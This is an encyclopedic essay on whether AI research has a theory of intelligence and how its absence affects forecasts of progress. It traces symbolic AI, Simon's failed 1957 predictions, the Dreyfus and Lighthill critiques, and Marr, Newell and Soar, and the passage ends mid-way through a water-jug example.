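# Does AI research have an adequate theory, and how does its absence affect predictions of progress?

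## What counts as a theory of intelligence, and where forecasts need one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to build machines that can reason, learn, perceive and act in ways that require intelligence in people. John McCarthy and three colleagues used the name in a 1955 funding proposal, and ten researchers met under that name at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, the next summer. The field has since produced programs that beat champions at chess, hold conversations and prove theorems, but it has no agreed theory of intelligence. Such a theory would be a general account of what intelligence is, how it works or what producing it requires, and testable claims would follow from it. The computer scientist Pei Wang pointed out in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that other sciences also have competing schools, but their researchers at least agree on which problems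 to study.

People in AI have long disagreed about whether engineers need a theory of intelligence to build human-level AI, and whether anyone needs one to predict when it will arrive. Human-level AI here means a machine that can do nearly all human cognitive tasks at least as well as people.

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computation, holds that theory has to come first. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, Deutsch argued that creating artificial general intelligence (AGI, many authors' name for human-level AI) is a problem of philosophy, not of computer science or brain science. On this view, people are intelligent because they create new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and a programmer who does not understand that process cannot specify what the program has to do. Deutsch's verdict in 2012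 was that the field had made no progress in six decades, by which Deutsch meant progress in understanding what brains do when they create an explanation. The verdict looks wrong if progress is measured by what programs can now do.

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for work on learning by trial and reward, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same decades. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the task into a program, which helped for a while. Then progress levelled off, and a more general method that could use more computation did better. The machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

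The technology analyst Benedict Evans argues in *Ways to think about AGI* (2024) that AI lacks a theory that would let us predict its progress. NASA's engineers had theories of gravity and rockets, so they could work out from weight, thrust and fuel whether a Saturn rocket would reach the moon. Evans says the makers of large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) can see their models improving but do not know how far they are from artificial general intelligence.

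Neither Deutsch's thesis nor Sutton's gives a date. Sutton wrote that general methods win "ultimately", and the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen objected that this could mean five years or a hundred. Deutsch allowed that only one idea might be missing, but someone could find it next year or next century.

### Five things people call a theory

The disagreement over whether AI has an adequate theory is partly about what "theory" means. In AI, the word refers to at least five different things, and a field can have some of them without the others.

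The most modest kind of theory is a definition or measure of intelligence. Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, and judges such definitions by four tests from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for research, and simplicity. A definition would fail on ordinary usage if it excluded average humans or included a program for sorting lists. The lack of an agreed definition directly affects forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models largely drafted under human direction, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, but the median date for "full automation of labor", which sounds like much the same thing, was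 2116.

A standard of ideal reasoning describes what a perfect reasoner would conclude or do, whether or not anything could meet that standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry reproduces a table from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook that separates this ideal from the study of people, distinguishing the goal of building systems that think or act like humans from that of building systems that think or act rationally. In chess, for example, a perfect player would follow every line of play to its end, assume the opponent always picks the best reply, and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. This procedure defines perfect play completely, but no computer can finish it from the opening position.

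A model of how minds work is a claim about people or other animals. The most ambitious example is Allen Newell's unified theory of cognition, a single set of mechanisms meant to explain all of human thought. Sutton's point is that such a model could be true of people and still be a poor blueprint for a machine.

Another kind of theory explains why a learning method works. In deep learning, engineers train many-layered neural networks on data by repeatedly making small corrections to their weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. A large network may have enough weights to memorise all its training data, yet it often generalises, performing well on examples that were not in that data. Someone could explain why without having any view on what intelligence is. In 2026, researchers were still arguing that a full explanation is possible.

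Finally, people use "theory" for a pattern fitted to measurements, such as a scaling law. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run it). In a typical one, each doubling of compute cuts the error by roughly the same percentage. Scaling laws give testable predictions but don't explain intelligence, so they are not theories of intelligence in the sense given above.

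Once these are distinguished, Deutsch and Sutton are less directly opposed than they look. Sutton rejects using models of the mind as blueprints, and relies heavily on an empirical regularity, the falling cost of computation. Deutsch asks for an account of what an intelligent program must be able to do. Their main disagreement is over whether search and learning, run on enough hardware, can find an ability that nobody has managed to specify.

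### Levels, paradigms and programmes

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave the usual vocabulary for that question in the early 1980s. He held that one can explain any information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what hardware it runs on. A cash register, for example, computes sums. It may do so by adding digits from the right and carrying, using either gears or circuits. Someone could know everything about the gears and still not know that the machine adds.

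AI has sometimes succeeded without a specification at Marr's top level, which describes what a system computes. IBM's Watson beat the two best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, although, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers had no agreed formal statement of what function a question-answerer computes. Almost everyone had expected the problem to stay open for a decade or more. Forecasts for Go were also wrong, even though its rules specify the problem exactly. According to the same entry, researchers widely put a computer victory at least a few decades off until Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top player Lee Sedol in 2016. The missing specification is therefore a poor explanation for the bad Watson forecast, since having one did not help anyone predict when a machine would play Go well.

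The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the shared theory, methods and exemplary results that let a science do routine work. Before a field has a paradigm, its members argue about which questions are worth asking and what would count as an answer. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the disputes over AGI forecasts are of this kind, and that more data alone may not settle them.

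Imre Lakatos, writing partly in reply to Kuhn, described research programmes as lines of work held together by a core assumption that members protect while they revise everything around it. In symbolic AI, which builds systems from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them, the core assumption was that thinking is symbol manipulation. When a program failed, its builders changed the rules or added knowledge and kept the assumption. Lakatos thought this reasonable as long as the revisions led to new successful predictions, and called a programme degenerating once they only explained away failures. Forecasters can find it hard for years to tell a degenerating programme from a healthy one with temporary setbacks.

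### Four ways to forecast

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, sorted published AI predictions by method. Four methods matter most: causal models, trend extrapolation, the outside view and expert judgement. They need theory to different degrees and at different steps.

An astronomer forecasts an eclipse using a causal model, which is an account of what produces the outcome. The astronomer starts with the positions, speeds and masses of the Sun, Earth and Moon, uses the law of gravity to calculate where they will be later, and works out by geometry where the shadow will fall. The same method would work if the Moon were farther away, but it cannot produce a forecast without the theory.

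Next year's chip density needs none of that. An analyst plots the number of transistors on a chip against the year, on a logarithmic scale, sees a nearly straight line and extends it. This is trend extrapolation: extending a measured curve without a model of what drives it. If the count doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years a starting count *N*₀ has grown to

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

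Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, proposed such a rule in 1965 with a doubling time of one year, and in 1975 changed it to two. Over one year, the first doubling time gives growth of 100 percent and the second gives 41 percent. Over ten years, they give growth by factors of 1,024 and 32. A small error about a trend therefore matters much more in a long-range forecast than in a short-range one.

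The contrast with eclipses is imperfect. Babylonian astronomers could predict lunar eclipses some two thousand years before anyone had a theory of gravity, because they knew that eclipses recur in a cycle of about 18 years and 11 days. But they could not tell from the cycle alone when the pattern would stop holding. Each series of eclipses in the cycle ends after twelve to fifteen centuries, and celestial mechanics explains when and why.

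Any trend has the same weakness. Armstrong and Sotala proposed a partial remedy, which is to ask whether the trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently in some respect that its defenders ignore. Moore's law passed this test fairly well, and seemed to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. Sarma and colleagues recount that Moore himself also called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip makers helped sustain the trend by treating it as a schedule they had to meet.

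Even a reliable trend may not lead to the thing one wants to predict. Many forecasters have reasoned that human-level AI will arrive when computers match the brain's computing power. The trend in computing power is reliable, but a theory should explain how that much power leads to intelligence. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasters assume this step instead of demonstrating it. Estimates of the brain's computing power also differ by orders of magnitude.

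How much that second problem affects a forecast depends on how fast the curve is rising. If computing power doubles every two years, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the forecast date by about twenty years. But the compute behind leading AI models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and at that rate the same error moves the date by only four or five years. Rapid growth reduces the error in the date for as long as the growth lasts, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has picked the wrong quantity to measure.

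Armstrong and Sotala describe the underlying issue as the difference between grind and insight. Grind is work that gets done if enough people and money go into it, and project managers predict it tolerably well. Insight is the arrival of an idea that nobody yet has. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, for which mathematicians seldom predicted a date of proof. Yet some problems of that kind have been solved partly by grind. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match, by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Machines and money may therefore help solve problems that once depended on a rare human idea, but it is no easier to predict which problem will be solved in which year.

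The outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, and it can put numbers even on how often insights occur. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* disputes the claim that AGI must be remote because it needs a new paradigm. The post lists the discoveries that led to today's language models, with the later entries in 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024. If new paradigms come every few years, needing another one is weak grounds for expecting a long wait. This is a good objection to the inference, but the list depends on a judgement that the 2024 entry, letting models reason at length before they answer, belongs in the same class as deep learning. Recent steps also tend to look larger than old ones. The outside view therefore needs a theory, or at least an opinion about which cases are alike, to choose its comparison class.

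The remaining method is expert judgement, where any theory stays in the expert's head. Psychologists have found that experts do well on repeated tasks, on problems they can break into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala checked forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive against conditions like these and found one clear point in their favour, that people expect and allow errors. They also tested this on a database of 95 such forecasts, but the results later needed correcting. When experts write down their criteria and combine them with a simple formula, the formula often beats the experts, so a forecaster can gain something from being explicit even without a theory.

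### Bias and uncertainty

Without a theory of intelligence, forecasters could consistently predict dates that are too early, or consistently predict dates that are too late. Or their errors could be scattered in both directions.

The difference is easy to state exactly. Take each forecast's error *e* to be the predicted year minus the actual year. Then

average of *e*² = (average of *e*)² + variance of *e*.

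The average error is the bias, and the variance measures how widely the errors scatter around it. Ten forecasters who all name a date twenty years too early have a bias of minus twenty and no scatter. If five are twenty years early and five are twenty years late, the bias is zero and the scatter is large. The average squared error is 400 in both cases. Anyone who learns of the bias can correct it by adding twenty years, but correcting the scatter requires new knowledge. Averaging many forecasts reduces the scatter from independent errors but leaves a shared error unchanged. Evans's complaint that surveying uncertain experts does not create certainty is sound to this extent. Sarma and colleagues add that AI forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may well be correlated.

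Lacking a theory of intelligence could bias a forecast in either direction. A planner who doesn't know what intelligence requires may overlook obstacles and predict a date that is too early. A sceptic may take the lack of an explanation as a sign that AI cannot be built yet, and so predict a date that is too late. Definitions can also bias forecasts. Prediction markets need a concrete test for "AGI" to settle bets, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes market dates too early, because a narrow test is easier to meet than the broad idea behind it.

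When the evidence supports nothing tighter than a sixty-year range, a forecaster is right to give one, and a five-year range would be overconfident. Such overconfidence is easy to mistake for bias, because a narrow range that misses by decades looks like a systematic error in one direction, even if the next forecast would have missed in the other.

Distinguishing a consistent bias from bad luck requires many forecasts with known outcomes, but human-level AI is a single event. If most forecasts of its arrival turn out to be too early, the forecasters could have been biased or just unlucky. Forecasts of smaller things, such as scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems), can be checked within months and build a track record. However, Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at these forecasts may not carry over to forecasting human-level AI.

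## 1955–1973: the symbol-processing hypothesis and the first forecasts

Anyone can check the first AI forecasts, because most of their deadlines passed decades ago. Some of the forecasters also believed they had the beginnings of a theory of intelligence, so the period shows how that belief can affect forecasts.

### The Dartmouth conjecture and the first programs

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name in a funding proposal, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. The proposal rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". This is less than a theory because it only assumes that a description exists, and nothing testable follows until someone writes the description down.

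The proposers allowed that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of the machines. This view matters for forecasting because, if the main obstacle is programming, a few clever people might overcome it quickly. The proposers hoped for a significant advance from ten people in one summer.

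Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, who worked between the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had the best candidate for the missing description. Newell and Simon came to Dartmouth with the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic using heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising steps without guaranteeing success. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces Newell's interest in heuristics to the mathematician George Polya, whose problem-solving classes he took as a physics student. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

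The General Problem Solver (GPS) followed in about 1957. Its central technique was means-ends analysis: compare the present situation with the goal, pick a difference between them, and apply an operation known to reduce that difference. If the operation does not yet apply, making it apply becomes a new, smaller goal. Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, illustrated the technique with a school equation. Suppose the problem is

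5*X* + 3 = 2*X* + 15,

and the goal is an expression with *X* alone on the left and a number on the right.

1. There is an unwanted 2*X* on the right. Subtracting it from both sides gives 3*X* + 3 = 15.
2. There is an unwanted 3 on the left. Subtracting it gives 3*X* = 12.
3. The *X* still has a coefficient of 3. Dividing by it gives *X* = 4.

Means-ends analysis is better than trying numbers for *X* until one works, because each step depends on what still needs fixing in the equation, and the permitted operations never change its solution.

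Most puzzles require some steps that lead away from the goal. GPS also solved the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. After five crossings of the shortest solution, four people are on the far side, and the only legal move that does not undo the last one sends two of them back. A program that could only make moves toward the goal would get stuck. GPS therefore combined means-ends analysis with search, following one line of attempts and going back to try another if it failed.

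GPS was called "general" because its programmers kept the problem-solving method separate from the facts about any particular puzzle, so the same method could work on logic or on river crossings. They also took many of its ideas from recordings of people thinking aloud while they solved problems, which made GPS both a design for a machine and a model of how people think. According to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, it set the paradigm for AI research for almost a decade.

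### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon stated the theory behind this work most fully in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbol structures and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. The symbols are physical patterns, such as electrical states in a memory.

Two conditions separate symbols from marks. A structure *designates* an object if having the structure lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can *interpret* a structure if the structure designates a process and the system can carry that process out. For example, a machine can interpret a stored instruction to subtract 2*X* from both sides of an equation because it can read the instruction and carry it out.

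Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis was that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" to mean that any large enough system of this kind can be organised to be generally intelligent. Their companion hypothesis was that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search, generating structures and modifying them until one is a solution.

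Newell and Simon dated the symbol-processing hypothesis to the mid-1950s and treated the next twenty years as a test of it. They took programs such as the Logic Theorist and GPS as evidence that symbol systems could be intelligent, and psychologists' success in modelling human problem solving with similar programs as evidence that people are symbol systems. They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, from which doctors could learn what kind of cause to look for but not which germ caused which illness.

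The symbol-processing hypothesis was a real candidate for a theory of intelligence, because it was general and Newell and Simon said plainly that it could be false. A generally intelligent system that did not manipulate symbols would refute the claim that symbol manipulation is necessary for general intelligence. The claim that it is sufficient is much harder to test, because a program's failure may only mean that its builders organised the symbols badly. Researchers could therefore easily protect this claim from refutation, as Lakatos thought they should protect the core of a research programme.

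The hypothesis also left out nearly everything a forecaster needs. Newell and Simon did not say how large the system must be, how to organise it, or how much work that would take. They admitted that they had no deep theoretical explanation of why programs did well at some tasks and badly at others. Newell kept working on these gaps, and the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes his 1990 unified theory of cognition as the result.

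### The forecasts of 1957 to 1972

To predict a date from this theory, a forecaster also had to assume that the remaining tasks would need only better heuristics, more knowledge and larger memories. That seemed to follow if all thinking is search over symbols, because programs were already proving theorems that way. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a recollection that the first researchers thought they would reach the core of human intellect if they understood great chess playing.

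Simon gave the best-known forecasts on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Newell published the talk as a joint paper, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon first told the audience that "we now have the elements of a theory" of heuristic problem solving, and that it applied to people and computers alike. He then made four predictions for the next ten years.

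| Forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though a person had posed it |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | There is no agreed date; in 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon took a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing |
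| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about them | This never came true of psychology as a whole, but by 1975 such models were prominent in research on problem solving and memory |

Going by these dates, the three forecasts about what computers would do took about forty years to come true instead of ten. The forecast about psychology came closest to being on time, perhaps because it was about how Simon's own colleagues would work. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) concludes that the most expert and imaginative people in a field can be so excited by its advances that they understate its difficulties.

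The theory was also wrong about how computers would win at chess. Newell and Simon noted in 1975 that grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches when choosing a move, while programs examined up to a million or more. They concluded that brute force had become a much less promising way to play good chess, and that a master-level program might need to store some 50,000 patterns. Deep Blue won by searching about 200 million positions a second. Someone who knew chess well could doubt the forecast without a rival theory of intelligence. On the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, one such person recalls that they had read about the program behind the prediction and laughed.

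I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, was more willing than most to give dates for human-level AI or something beyond it. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 Good guessed 1978. By 1970 Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every human intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. Good was right to state error ranges, but they were too narrow.

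Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is thirty years, the deadline was 1997. That quotation is genuine, but Muehlhauser found that two others from the period need to be treated with more care.

*Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. There are good reasons to distrust the article, which also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon. In a later interview, Minsky recalled that he and John McCarthy had agreed that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of either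 of them using such a range dates from 1977.

The other is Simon's statement in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the surrounding passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or face-to-face service. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI. The passage only partly supports this reading, because comparative advantage depends on relative cost, and people can keep a job that machines are also able to do. Simon made this distinction himself, describing what machines could do "technologically" before saying what people would do "economically".

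Famous quotations are a poor sample of opinion, because most early AI papers contained no forecast and optimists may have had more reason to write one. The first known survey, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Some 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said later than that (the total is 101 because of rounding). The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022. The group that expected it by 1992 was wrong, but the largest group expected it after 2022. Researchers had met some disappointments by 1972, so the survey is not good evidence of what the field believed in 1957.

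Some researchers in the field had doubts before then. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth proposers, pointed out in 1961 that a computer can imitate a process only if someone describes it exactly, and that nobody could do this for the brain. Shannon suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a different kind of computer, in which no single component has a simple, describable job. On the same panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs answered Minsky's hopeful bets by asking how long people would have to wait, and declined to make a forecast.

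### Dreyfus's critique

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the fullest attack on the theory. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired him as a consultant, through a brother who worked there, to evaluate the research led by Newell and Simon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) attacked what he called the associationist assumption, that all thinking breaks down into simple, determinate steps like those of a digital computer.

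Part of the evidence came from Newell and Simon's own experiments. They had compared the steps GPS took on a logic problem with a transcript of a person solving the same problem, and reported five mismatches. In one, the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which GPS had no mechanism to do. Newell and Simon suggested giving the program a little hindsight. Dreyfus compared them to ancient astronomers who added epicycles to save a failing theory.

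Dreyfus argued that people avoid long searches by using abilities that programs lacked. In one transcript, a chess player began by noticing that an enemy rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus thought it implausible that the player had checked the pieces one by one. He thought information at the edge of the player's attention had made that part of the board stand out. In his view, people can also tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, and can leave a word's meaning vague until the context settles it.

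The difficulty is greatest where no one can list in advance what might matter. A person betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past races. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checks every such possibility will never finish, and one that ignores them will sometimes miss the decisive fact. Dreyfus concluded that computers could handle rote and simple formal tasks, would make only limited progress on complex formal tasks such as chess, and could not handle everyday activities such as using language.

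Dreyfus's argument about forecasting is separate from this psychology and easier to defend. AI projects tended to succeed early and then stall. For example, researchers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, but after ten more years and about $16 million from the American government, they still could not produce good automatic translation. They had solved many problems, but only the easy ones. To count each success as progress towards human intelligence, one must assume that all intelligent tasks lie along a single continuum. By the same reasoning, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. This is a good reason not to infer from early successes that little distance remains, but it does not show that the remaining distance is long.

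Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, gave the most detailed reply in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert 1968). He defended Simon against the charge of hiding difficulties and denied that the field had stalled. Dreyfus had relied mostly on old papers. He had also written that no chess program could play even at amateur level, and a program then beat him. Papert also objected that when one method failed at a task, Dreyfus concluded that every method would. His strongest objection was that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. A machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity of those of the 1960s might do what they could not.

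Muehlhauser expected to side with the original paper's critics, but after reading it he thought it was largely correct about the AI methods of its time, for roughly the right reasons. Simon's deadline passed unmet, and language and pattern recognition stayed hard for decades. In a later essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described a rival school that modelled networks of neurons instead of symbols and took learning, not problem solving, as its model of intelligence. That approach eventually succeeded at much of what Dreyfus had thought hardest.

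But it did so on digital computers. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus's remarks about what a "digital computer" cannot do as loose references to computers programmed with the methods of the day. Some passages support this reading, but in others Dreyfus contended that machines able to do everyday tasks "could not be digital computers", and predicted that there would always be games that people can win and machines cannot.

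Dreyfus also had evidence to the contrary. The logician Hao Wang had written a program without heuristics that proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's target theorems in under five minutes. Dreyfus observed that programs without heuristics did at least as well as heuristic programs wherever anyone had compared them. Sutton later based *The Bitter Lesson* on much the same observation. Dreyfus took it as a sign that heuristics were a dead end, and thought brute force was probably near its limit too.

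### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's view of AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his assessment and replies from researchers. After two months of reading and correspondence, he divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a category between them that was mainly building robots. He approved of the first two in principle and found little reason to fund the third.

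Lighthill's main technical criticism was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *B* options at each step and looks *D* steps ahead, the number of sequences it must consider is

*N* = *B*^*D*.

Choosing among 10 options at each of 10 steps gives 10 billion possible sequences. A machine that checks a million a second, far more than any computer of 1973 could manage, would check them all in under three hours. With 20 steps, it would need about three million years. Faster hardware helps little, because a machine a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. If computers double in speed every two years, each extra step requires more than six years of hardware progress.

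A heuristic that narrows 10 options at each step to the best 3 cuts a search 20 steps deep from three million years to about an hour. But the heuristic must never discard the step that leads to the solution, and a rule that reliable usually depends on detailed knowledge of the task. A general method could therefore solve small examples of many kinds of problem but no large ones. This explains the early successes and later stalls better than a lack of effort does.

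McCarthy replied to Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start, and that the purpose of heuristics was to reduce it. The Dartmouth proposal supports this, since it had already dismissed trying every possible answer as inefficient. McCarthy conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics. He also objected that Lighthill's categories had no place for AI's main scientific aim, which was to study problem solving itself, whether by a person or a machine.

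Neither McCarthy nor Lighthill forecast well. McCarthy had bet £250 that chess programs would do much better by 1978, and lost. According to the *Lighthill report* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, Lighthill expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, the study of the nervous system would merge with psychology and biology, and researchers would abandon robot-building, the category in between. They did not abandon it, although the report damaged British confidence in AI so badly that the field took almost a decade to recover there.

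McCarthy also wrote in his review that every now and then someone invents a general scheme that is supposed to handle any problem once the machine has the relevant knowledge. He attributed earlier published predictions of what computers would achieve, and by when, to this belief about GPS and at least one later scheme. McCarthy thought the inventors might have met those goals if they had been right about their schemes.

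In this way a wrong theory can do a forecaster more harm than having none. Pierce had no theory and offered no date. McCarthy's 1977 range of five to five hundred years was nearly useless for planning but hard to get wrong. Simon's theory seemed to justify ruling out everything beyond ten years. Dreyfus's view of human thought led to the opposite error, predictions that were too pessimistic about digital computers. Still, the symbol hypothesis cannot explain all of the early optimism. Good's 1962 date rested on the argument that the hard part would be building a machine with a small lizard's latent intelligence, and that going from there to a human baby and then a Newton would mostly cost money.

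## 1973–1990: the search for a unified theory of cognition

By the early 1970s some of AI's founders said openly that the field's theory had gaps. McCarthy (1971), in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence*, called knowledge of both machine and human intelligence primitive, and said that for many things people do, nobody had a clear idea of any mechanism. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Researchers instead argued about what kind of theory was missing and whether anyone could find it.

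### Twenty questions

Newell's complaint about experimental psychology is the best known. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1973) commented on all the papers at a symposium. He found each one excellent but could not combine them into a coherent account. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had studied and 24 either-or questions they used to explain them, such as whether people process information one item at a time or in parallel.

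Psychologists worked as if they were playing twenty questions with nature. They asked a yes-or-no question, hoped to settle it, and went on to the next, but they never settled any. For example, people who hear different items in each ear find it easier to report one ear at a time. Eighteen years and hundreds of papers after the first explanation of this, *Science* had just published another. Newell expected thirty more years of such work to produce about a hundred more phenomena and forty more questions, and he could not convince himself that the results would add up to a science of the mind.

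Part of the trouble was that people can do the same task by different methods, and experimenters averaged their results across those methods. Suppose ten people each learn an answer in a single jump, the first on trial one, the second on trial two, and so on. The group's average score rises smoothly by ten percentage points per trial, though nobody learned gradually. Newell wanted psychologists to find the fixed machinery of the mind first, including the control structure that determines which operation comes next. They would then have a causal model of behaviour, and could work out what a person was likely to do from the person's goals and the task.

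Newell suggested three remedies: build models complete enough to perform the experimental task, study the whole of one complex task such as chess, or write a single program that performs all the small tasks. He spent much of his later career on the single program.

He exempted AI from the complaint because new programs kept doing everything their predecessors did and more. He singled out Terry Winograd's SHRDLU as a genuine advance. The program discussed and moved simulated toy blocks in response to typed English.

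### Marr's two types of theory

Marr, who later distinguished the three levels of explanation, was less impressed by SHRDLU. *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View* (Marr, 1977) lists it among well-known programs that were either too simple to be interesting as theories or too complicated given how badly they worked.

Marr wanted what he called a Type 1 theory, a clean account of what a process computes and why. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, has such a theory because mathematicians have defined it exactly. An engineer can compute it with a fast algorithm or with lenses and light. Researchers have to find a Type 1 theory only once, so results accumulate as they do in mathematics.

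But some problems may have only a Type 2 theory, in which many processes act at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description". Marr's example was protein folding. Only a few of the forces on a protein chain matter at any moment, but which ones matter keeps changing, so a theory that leaves some out will fail. The most promising work in 1977 simulated the whole process by brute force. Marr suspected that English grammar might be similar, a collection of conventions for putting thoughts into a sequence of words, with no deep principle.

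Researchers can't easily tell which type of problem they are dealing with. A Type 1 theory may exist even if no one has found it, and a large program that works may obscure it with many small design decisions. This also makes progress harder to forecast. A problem with an undiscovered Type 1 theory may resist all effort until someone has the right idea, while programmers can steadily improve performance on a Type 2 problem by adding one process after another. Whether a problem requires insight or grind, in Armstrong and Sotala's terms, therefore depends on its type, which may be unknown until someone solves it.

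Engineers have since made progress on both of Marr's examples by training neural networks on data, without first finding a concise theory. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments, and language models now write grammatical English. By Marr's own reasoning, though, this success does not prove that no such theory exists.

Marr also attacked production systems, the sets of if-then rules that Newell and Simon used to model human thought. He thought researchers should start with things people do fluently, such as seeing, and work out what problem the mind is solving. Newell and Simon had started with puzzles people find hard, and Marr complained that the only thing in favor of their mechanisms was that they failed at the same things people do. Newell kept the production systems and tried to build a whole mind out of them.

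### Soar

Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom wrote the first version of Soar in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes to which programmers add knowledge. It treats every task as a search through a problem space, which consists of possible states and operators that change one state into another. Soar uses production rules to propose operators and determine which are preferable, then picks one, applies it and repeats the process.

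The water-jug puzzle, the example in *NL2GenSym* (2025), shows what happens when Soar's rules don't determine its next step. One version has a tap, a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug, and the goal is to have exactly one litre in the smaller jug. Soar might reach a state with three litres in each jug.

1. Rules propose four operators: fill the large jug, empty it, empty the small jug, or pour the small jug into the large one.
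2. No rule prefers any of the four, so Soar cannot choose. This is an impasse.
3. Soar creates a subgoal of choosing an operator, and tries the candidates on an internal copy of the state. Pouring tops up the large jug with two litres and leaves one litre in the small jug, which solves the puzzle.
4. Soar returns to the original state with a preference for pouring, and pours.
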